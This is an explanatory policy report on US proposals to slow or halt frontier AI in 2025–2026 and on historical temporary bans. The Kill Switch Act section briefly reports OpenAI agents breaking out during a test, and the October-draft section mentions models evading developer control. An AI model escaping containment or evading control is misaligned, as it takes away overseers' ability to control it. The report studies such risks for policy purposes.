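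The House of Representatives passed the ten-year version of the moratorium in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package covering many unrelated subjects. It would have restrained regulators, not AI companies. State legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills at the time, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) explains that the US Chamber of Commerce and other supporters argued that companies needed consistent rules and that Congress needed time to write them.

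Critics objected that ten years was far too long for such an uncertain technology. Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas, tried to save the measure by cutting the term to five years. Under their revision, states that ignored the moratorium would risk only their share of a new $500 million fund. States could keep some laws on subjects such as children's online safety if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics expected years of lawsuits over that phrase. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July.

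Shortening the moratorium from ten years to five did not answer the main complaint, that Congress had nothing to put in place of the state laws. A five-year freeze could still have blocked more laws like the one Tennessee had recently passed to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Negotiators had offered Blackburn the shorter term, but she said Congress should pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy law before any moratorium began. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also wanted states to keep their powers.

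Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, so the count doesn't show how many senators would have accepted a five-year moratorium with clearer exceptions.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models but not laws on how people use them. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.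 Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act that summer, which would still have barred states from placing certain new obligations on developers. On 19 November Trahan published a revised plan that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes these changes. Obernolte had not agreed to the revised plan by the end of the month.

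Over 18 months, sponsors shortened the term from ten years to five and then to three, but the objections continued. Trahan then changed which laws the bill would override. Elections had changed the majority in Congress by that point, so she may have been responding to her party's new strength as much as to the critics. Still, the episode suggests that an end date is a poor substitute for changing the part of a rule that people object to.

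### Moratoria on data centres

Sanders's data centre bill of March 2026 sets demanding conditions for lifting its moratorium. Under the text of the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
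- workers benefit from AI, through policies to prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can reject a data centre.

At least one of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium, because otherwise companies could argue in court that some new AI law had already met the conditions. But a later Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the demands. The long list probably makes a deal harder to reach, since a Republican who wants the government to test AI models might well reject a deal that also requires union jobs and wealth-sharing.

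The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the bill before its sponsors had formally announced it. In a statement to the Washington Examiner, the group warned of lost jobs and tax revenue and said a halt "risks rationing access to digital services". Congress has shown more interest in who pays for data centres than in stopping them. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data centres' costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

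Local voters have gone further, passing more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in the November elections, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, cites a lower figure of about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45 on the ballot, or nearly three-quarters. Neither count separates short moratoria from permanent limits, so they don't show which voters preferred. People mostly voted over electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and residents who dislike the noise have little reason to want a ban that expires.

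Some pauses on data centres are conditional, such as one in Texas in August 2026 that was pending audits. That condition is much narrower than the one in Sanders's bill, because an audit can finish without agreement from Congress or a state legislature.

Local limits probably do little to slow frontier AI if developers can build elsewhere. A national moratorium would do more. Sanders's bill would stop work on sites already under construction and block upgrades to existing ones. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move the work abroad.

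Even so, developers would keep the computers they have and could find better ways to use them. Suppose that without the moratorium, the computing power available for training would double every year. And suppose algorithms improve at the rate in MIRI's draft treaty, so that each year, reaching a given capability takes a third as many operations as the year before. Effective computing power would then grow by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6 a year. If the moratorium froze computing power, better algorithms would still provide a factor of 3. That is about 1.6 doublings a year instead of 2.6, or roughly 60% of the original pace.

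The true figure could be lower if the freeze also slowed research, or higher for a few years if companies moved chips from serving customers to training. A data centre moratorium would therefore slow AI development, but imprecisely, and it would affect hospitals and shops that use AI as well as the labs.

### The October draft and the White House accord

The draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists showed lawmakers in October 2026 is a triggered rule with a very high threshold. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

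CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays details of the draft bill from Politico, which obtained a copy. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine AI labs and their models. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

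The draft would also forbid any other federal agency or official to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic had a recent reason to want this, since export controls had kept two of its models offline from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A court hearing would protect a company from an arbitrary order of that kind, but it would take time, and a judge might struggle to decide whether a model that had escaped its test environment threatened 50 lives or none.

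Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that no incident companies had disclosed by then had caused harm on the scale described in the draft. The draft's test is based on risk rather than past harm, so the government could in theory act before anyone died. In practice, officials would need strong evidence of a catastrophe that had not yet happened, and few tests of AI models provide it.

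Anthropic said the draft reflected the framework it published in June and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of LawAI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After Amodei's essay of 30 November, Bullock described it as a bill under which "no one can constrain us", according to Common Dreams.

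A Senate draft from September offered a similar exchange, in which the federal government would gain the power to block unsafe models and the states would lose some of their power (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three other Senate proposals, from Republicans John Kennedy and Josh Hawley and from Sanders, had no vote date as of that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

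Trump and the industry reached an agreement much faster than Congress. In September, Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

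Zuckerberg and Huang reject an imposed slowdown, and they could sign the accord because it doesn't impose one. An auditor might persuade a company to delay a model, but the company could ignore the advice. The accord shows that a government can quickly get agreement to a rule that requires little of companies, but it provides no evidence on whether a more demanding rule would pass more easily with an end date.

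### AI in the November elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

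The 56% is a weak mandate for slowing AI development because the question also covered data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence. Voters were also unhappy about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes.

Two groups of political funders fought over AI regulation. Anthropic and Amodei back Public First, which wants stricter rules. Leading the Future wants lighter federal rules, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

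| Group | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The second group's higher success rate does not show that voters preferred its views, because the group supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with almost no record on AI. Its best-known success came in a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, who lost. But it also helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of state AI laws in California and Colorado.

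The industry's spending was less effective in close races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together and finds that their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of this money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the figures can't isolate the effect of AI money. In South Carolina, AI funders spent more than $4 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

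*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both AI groups largely stayed out of the general election after the primaries. Members of Congress may still conclude from the results that they have less reason than before November to fear the industry's money if they vote for strict AI rules. This could matter more to a bill's chances than whether the bill has an end date.

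### What congressional leaders have said since

Several Democrats want to act immediately. Greg Casar said the new House majority must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the superintelligence ban, wants a pause on advanced AI to lead the party's agenda from its first day in control, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

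The party's leaders have promised less. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one because it would take work away from their committees. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not said whether he wants a joint House-Senate committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these disputes and the launch of a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety.

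Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before he joins the House leadership in January, and he thinks it could. The bill has a Republican co-sponsor. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

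Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have applied to that attack. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and one of the models was an unreleased prototype.

Any bill passed next year will need Republican votes or Trump's signature. If all 56 Democratic-aligned senators support a bill, it needs four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto. An override would also need about 31 Republicans in the House if every member voted. An end date might attract four Republican senators who were already close to agreeing, but it is much less likely to attract 11 who would have to defy Trump.

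### Bills to halt or pace development

Three bills were under serious discussion by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would give the government power to block dangerous ones.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a fuller draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the third. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare all three and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The proposals differ from one another, and from the October draft, in who could stop a model and when:

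| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| October draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | After a serious incident outside testing |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, with emergency powers for immediate threats |
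| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before any release, unless the regulator approves the model |

Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the speed of development. Under the act, the government's AI testing body, CAISI, could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into building them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

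Unlike Amodei's waiting period, the Act does not set a number of days between models. CAISI might limit growth by imposing a wait, but it might also set a limit so high that it affected no company. Congress would leave the hardest decision to officials working for a president who opposes slowing down.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on pace could not start before the middle of 2028. Like a sunset clause, this delay lightens the burden on companies, but at the start of the law's life. If the danger arrives soon, a late start could be much worse than an early end. A two-year rule that began immediately would at least cover the period that worries Amodei most.

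Other members have proposed conditional or renewable restrictions. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress puts federal safeguards in place. Pramila Jayapal would make AI companies obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If nobody acted, Khanna's ban would continue and a charter would presumably lapse, so deadlock would hurt the companies under both proposals.

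California may act before Congress. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would limit how much computing power a company could use for AI research done by AI. Wiblin, who wants the plan to pass, notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of both houses of the legislature and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The plan's supporters may therefore not need an end date to win over opponents, though companies could still challenge the law in court.

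### Proposals by form of rule and outcome

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | State AI laws | Fixed-term, ten years and then five | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | State laws on AI development | Fixed-term, three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| Data centre moratorium | Construction and upgrades | Conditional | Not passed |
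| Local data centre measures | Construction | Various | About 33 to more than 40 passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced AI for a time | Permanent ban with a conditional pause | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems involved in serious incidents | Triggered | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Models posing imminent risk | Triggered | Under revision |
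| October draft | Models posing imminent risk | Triggered, by court order | Circulated to lawmakers |
| White House accord | Nothing by law | Voluntary | Signed |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models and the pace of development | Triggered halts, permanent power over pace | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Permanent licensing | Introduced |
| California plan | Dangerous models and self-improvement | Triggered halts, permanent power to cap | Recommendations only |

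Both fixed-term rules in the table would have limited state regulation. The claim about temporary laws is mainly about rules that would slow American frontier AI until a set date and then lapse. None of the proposals would do this, so Congress has never tested such a rule. Most sponsors who want a limited restriction have instead proposed one that takes effect only when a trigger is met, perhaps because it would barely affect a company whose models cause no trouble.

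Export controls are a closer comparison, and proposals for them have moved away from end dates. One proposal before Congress would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. After the Nvidia scandal in November, which involved a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members circulated a revised AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. House leaders of both parties support adding some chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers may see little need for an end date when they agree on a danger and a foreign rival bears much of the burden.

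Even a longer run of failures would be weak evidence that end dates don't help, because most bills fail anyway. In Fagan and Bilgel's sample, time-limited bills had a 13% chance of passing and other bills had a 5% chance. If Congress considered five fixed-term AI bills, each with a 13% chance, all five would fail about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). If the end date made no difference and each had only a 5% chance, all five would fail about 77% of the time, which is only about one and a half times as often.

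## What became of earlier temporary bans and moratoria

No legislature has yet put a fixed-term limit on frontier AI, but temporary bans in other fields have reached their end dates. Congress let a ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. It repeatedly renewed a three-year ban on internet taxes, then made it permanent. Supporters of an AI moratorium fear that companies will wait for it to expire, while sceptics fear that it will never end, and both have happened with earlier rules.

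### Why legislators renew some temporary laws

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* explains renewal in terms of the fallback, the permanent policy that applies if legislators do nothing. A US bill usually needs the agreement of a few key people, including the president, the 60th senator and the median member of the House majority. When a temporary law expires, they can pass a new proposal if they all prefer it to the fallback. If every change from the fallback would leave at least one of them worse off, the temporary law lapses and the fallback takes effect.

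Suppose a temporary 35-day waiting period for AI developers is about to expire. Extending it takes the votes of three legislators. The sceptic would ideally like a wait of 20 days, the moderate 60 and the supporter 90, and each votes for whichever option is closer to that ideal. The moderate and the supporter always vote to extend the rule, so the sceptic decides the outcome:

| Situation when the rule expires | Fallback | The sceptic's choice | Result |
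|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | No wait | 35 days is 15 from the ideal, no wait is 20 | Renewed |
| Congress has also passed a permanent 25-day wait | 25 days | 35 days is 15 from the ideal, 25 days is 5 | Lapses to 25 days |
| A new sceptic wants no wait at all | No wait | 35 days is 35 from the ideal, no wait is 0 | Lapses completely |

The temporary rule is the same in every row, but what happens to it depends on the fallback and on who has a vote. If the temporary wait had been 50 days, the original sceptic would have refused to extend it unchanged. But all three would still have preferred a 35-day wait to none, so they could have renewed the rule in a weaker form, which also counts as renewal in the article.

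If people who want to slow AI won a weak permanent testing law and a strong two-year waiting period in the same bill, the testing law might help to end the waiting period by giving sceptics something tolerable to fall back on.

The theory also explains why some temporary laws are renewed for centuries. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In a passage that Gersen discusses, Alexander Hamilton expected this limit to make members reconsider the need for an army at each vote and to give the opposition a chance to warn the public. More than two centuries later, Congress still funds an army, because very few members could accept having none if the funding lapsed.

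Legislators may also renew temporary laws out of habit. In the 1970s American campaigners promoted sunset clauses as a way to shrink the government, but legislators rubber-stamped the renewal of most laws with such clauses as soon as they expired, according to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*. Gersen suggests that legislators may examine a law less closely at renewal than when they first passed it.

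The example with three legislators leaves out a lot. Real legislators trade votes on unrelated subjects, and party leaders can refuse to hold a vote on a bill that would pass. Treaties and voluntary pauses have different rules for who must agree.

### Two bans that lapsed

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic rifles, and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. The House had approved the ban by 216 votes to 214, and its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to win over wavering colleagues. The attorney general was to study the effect on crime in the meantime. But people could keep and resell the weapons and magazines they already owned, so any effect would have been gradual. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, thought in 2004 that it was still too early to judge.

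That March the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders never put one to a vote. Gersen notes that some members had proposed making the ban permanent. It lapsed in September because House leaders were content with the default, which was no federal ban.

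California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras is closer to AI regulation. Phil Ting, a Democrat in the State Assembly, introduced it as a permanent ban in 2019, then cut it to seven years and finally to three. He told CalMatters (2019) that senators "had a concern with the length of time". Police groups had objected that the ban would deny them useful technology at events such as the Los Angeles Olympics. A Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial, *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022), blames pressure from police groups for the time limit.

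California's AB 1215 barred police from using facial recognition on officers' cameras or the data from them, and let anyone ask a court to stop a violation (LegiScan, *California 2019 AB1215 Chaptered*, 2019). The ban was set to expire on 1 January 2023. When the bill passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that it hoped the state would use the three years to evaluate the technology and then ban it permanently, but the law did not require an evaluation.

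The limited evidence mostly favoured the ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023) cites a 2020 finding by a Purdue University researcher that facial recognition had error rates of up to 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. When a Senate committee considered extending the ban, its staff had seen no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered the police, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1814* (2024).

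The ban lapsed anyway. In May 2022 the state Senate voted 19 to 9 for a bill to make it permanent, which FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022) records as a refusal to pass. The bill needed 21 votes, a majority of the Senate's 40 seats. At least ten senators who didn't vote on the bill were present that day, because 38 voted on a procedural motion about it. By not voting, they helped defeat the bill without openly opposing it. If the 2019 law had been permanent, the police and their allies would have needed 21 votes to repeal it.

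Supporters struggled to restore the ban. In 2023 Lori Wilson, another Assembly member, proposed bringing it back for ten years. A committee cut the term to three because the technology was improving quickly, and the bill stalled in the Senate that September. Ting no longer thought a full ban could pass, according to Government Technology's *California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech*. By 2024 he was proposing only to bar police from arresting or searching anyone based solely on a facial recognition match. The state's police chiefs supported his bill, but dozens of groups opposed it, including his former ally EFF.

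### A pause that ended in safety rules

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that these experiments could create, for example, bacteria that carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. The group set no end date. They wanted the pause to last until researchers had better assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting to discuss both.

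The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 140 participants agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, including special laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

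Researchers as a group seem to have respected the pause, although it had no legal force. It ended after seven months because the scientists who had asked for it also wanted to get back to work and had found precautions that most of them could accept. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines.

### Two halts that outlasted their original plans

In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill that stopped US nuclear tests for nine months. He disliked the restriction, but the bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Some senators wanted to end testing at once and others wanted to keep checking that warheads were safe, so Congress allowed up to 15 tests after the nine months. All testing was to stop after September 1996 unless another country tested. The government was supposed to use the time to negotiate a worldwide ban.

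President Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the halt in July 1993 and again the next year, even though China had tested in the meantime. His administration also funded a large programme at the weapons laboratories to study warheads with computers and non-nuclear experiments, which gave them work that didn't depend on a return to testing. In 1998 India and Pakistan tested, which under the 1992 law lifted the American ban. In 1999 the Senate refused to ratify the worldwide treaty. The United States still didn't resume testing, although by then the president was choosing not to test and the law no longer required it.

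The whaling moratorium lasted for a different reason. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose members then included both whaling countries and their critics, voted 25 to 7 to cut commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. Governments that wanted time for research could therefore vote with those that wanted to end whaling altogether.

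In 1994 the Commission accepted a method its scientists had developed for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the method to allow commercial whaling. Many members had come to oppose commercial whaling at any level. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter of the voting members can keep them at zero. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same.

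A sceptic of AI regulation could reasonably cite this case. The scientists did what the Commission asked, but the restriction stayed because some of its supporters had never wanted it to be temporary. A halt to AI that lasted until experts agreed AI was safe could also attract some supporters who want it to be temporary and others who want it to be permanent.

### Two temporary rules that became permanent

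The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. State and local officials had pressed for a short term because they feared losing revenue. In the meantime, a 19-member commission was to recommend how to tax online commerce. By 2000 a majority of the commission supported a report, but not the two-thirds required for formal recommendations.

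Congress renewed the ban on internet access taxes in 2001, 2004 and 2007, sometimes after it had lapsed, then extended it several more times and made it permanent in February 2016. The renewals make sense because ending the ban for good could have added new taxes to millions of customers' internet bills, and few members of Congress wanted the blame. Internet companies also had good reason to lobby for renewal. Because this ban restrained governments and helped an industry, it is a much better precedent for a moratorium on state AI laws than for one on AI development.

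The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and other countries were reluctant to give up the nuclear option for ever. Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, describes a compromise under which the members would hold a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

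Unlike an ordinary sunset clause, the text reproduced in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists only ways to extend the treaty, not to end it. In effect, the members were choosing between a permanent treaty and one they would have to keep renewing.

Many non-nuclear states preferred to keep renewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) rather than make it permanent. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) explains that they were disappointed with progress on disarmament and feared a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons forever without having to answer for it. Malaysia's delegate told the conference that the two largest arsenals together held 40,000 warheads, compared with 38,700 in 1970. Mexico's chief negotiator suggested an extension of perhaps ten years, during which the nuclear powers should agree to ban their weapons. South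 Africa suggested a series of fixed periods, with a vote to start each new one.

The United States, Russia and their allies campaigned hard for a permanent treaty. In September 1994 the United States could count on only 50 to 60 states, well short of a majority. The American negotiator, Thomas Graham, visited more than 50 countries, and the US government lobbied Nelson Mandela directly. South Africa came to support a permanent extension. By the decision in May 1995, 111 of the 175 states at the conference were sponsoring a proposal for one.

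Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, avoided a divisive vote by asking members to agree only that a majority favored permanence, an approach the Acronym Institute calls "ingenious". Malaysia protested that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. In return for accepting permanence, critics got a review conference every five years, a list of disarmament principles that included a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East.

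Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by the 1996 deadline, but it has not taken effect because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. In 1995, the non-nuclear states had given up their one chance to withhold renewal of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left them with less leverage to make the nuclear powers keep their promises. Regulators could face the same problem if they lifted a limit on AI in exchange for promises of future safety work.

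### What decided the outcomes

| Rule | What would happen if nobody acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | It would end | Lapsed after ten years |
| California's facial recognition ban | It would end | Lapsed after three years |
| Pause on DNA experiments | It would continue | Safety rules replaced most of it after seven months |
| US nuclear test moratorium | Limited testing could resume | Presidents kept extending it |
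| Whaling moratorium | Catch limits would stay at zero | Stayed in force, though a few countries whale outside it |
| Internet tax ban | It would end | Renewed repeatedly, then made permanent |
| NPT | Unclear, because members had to choose an extension | Made permanent |

Whether a ban continued or lapsed by default clearly affected its survival. A minority can preserve the whaling moratorium, while a 19 to 9 vote in California was not enough to save the facial recognition ban. But the default did not always decide the outcome, since the internet tax ban and the nuclear test moratorium both continued past dates on which they could have ended.

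Powerful groups wanted the internet tax ban and the nuclear measures to continue. Internet companies had based their prices on the tax ban, and the weapons laboratories had a new programme that replaced testing. The nuclear powers wanted the NPT to last because it preserved their advantage. California's ban had committed supporters, including more than 50 civil rights and social justice groups in 2023, but none of them had a business that depended on it, and the police had a concrete reason to want it gone.

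By the same reasoning, companies that sell safety audits might defend a temporary limit on AI when it came up for renewal, and a leading lab might join them if the limit also held back its rivals. But most developers would be waiting to train larger models, and auditors are unlikely to have as much money as they do. Clinton could win over the weapons laboratories because he had something else to offer them. Research on existing models might keep an AI lab's scientists busy, but shareholders would see it as a poor substitute for a new product.

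Compliance was easier to see in some cases than in others. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so Clinton knew when China had tested. In California, more than 30 agencies in the San Diego area shared a facial recognition system that shut down on the day the ban began, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for states' powers. The regional government announced the shutdown in a public agenda. Other police use was harder to detect. The Los Angeles police had at times denied using facial recognition, but had run nearly 30,000 searches since 2009.

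Visible compliance didn't guarantee renewal. Congress let the ban lapse even though everyone could see that American companies had stopped making the banned rifles. Visibility probably matters more between rival states, where each needs to know that the other has stopped, than within one country whose government can demand records.

The planned reviews had little influence. Koper's evaluation did not settle the argument over assault weapons, the tax commission could not agree, and the whaling scientists' method went unused. The pause on DNA experiments was the only one of these cases in which an assessment of the danger led fairly directly to new rules, and there the people who assessed the danger also wrote the rules and had to follow them. This record counts against the idea that Congress would try a limit on AI for a year or two and then keep it only if it worked.

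### How far these cases apply to AI

Two of these seven rules lapsed, but the cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often temporary rules succeed or lapse. People remember these rules because they were important or fiercely disputed, and a different selection could easily have included more lapses or none. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list every temporary restriction that certain legislatures passed over a set period, including the forgotten ones, and record what became of each.

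The cases also differ from frontier AI in ways that could change the outcome. The NPT mainly restrained states without nuclear weapons, and the strongest countries campaigned to extend it. A limit on frontier AI would most restrict the leading companies and countries, so its strongest members might be the first to want it to end. The test moratorium did restrain a leading country, but that country had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its arsenal without more.

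The biologists who paused in 1974 gave up little money, since the biotechnology industry barely existed. A scientist who secretly broke the pause would also have gained little, because researchers earn credit by publishing. An AI company could profit from a secret training run without revealing how it built the model, and a government could use the results in secret.

The restricted activity also changes faster in AI. Catching a whale was much the same in 1990 as in 1982. But after eight years of better algorithms, a limit on the computing power used to train AI might restrain very little, and legislators would then have to write a new rule instead of renewing the old one.

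Finally, legislators could foresee much of what would happen if the earlier rules ended, because Congress knew what an internet tax or a semi-automatic rifle was. They would disagree about what would happen if a rule on superintelligence ended, since one member might expect a medical breakthrough and another a catastrophe. The theory of renewal can't be used to predict how key legislators will vote when they disagree so deeply about this.

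## How long a delay would have to last, and how it would end

Congress could renew a moratorium several times and still end it too early. Amodei hoped in September that one or two extra years would make a large difference, while MIRI's researchers think a halt could take decades. The choice between these timescales depends on what people would do with the time and whether rival countries would keep their word for that long.

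### Uses for the time

Most supporters of a slowdown want time for alignment research, interpretability, better tests and better security. They tend to give one time estimate for the whole effort rather than one for each part.

Security work is probably the easiest to schedule, because engineers know roughly what they have to build. Equipment for monitoring data centres should take one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a plan its author helped to write.

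Testing is harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours of testing, none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A pause that ended when the system passed the private test would have ended too soon.

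In interpretability, some researchers hope to list all the concepts a model uses and use that list to explain its output. Finke notes that they have no agreed way to tell when such a list is good enough. Other researchers want mathematical proof that a system is safe, but many developers treat such proof as unattainable.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work. But he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman systems, which he thinks could come within two to three years. Reed, who interviewed Irving, reports that he wants to slow development now and try a much wider range of alignment research.

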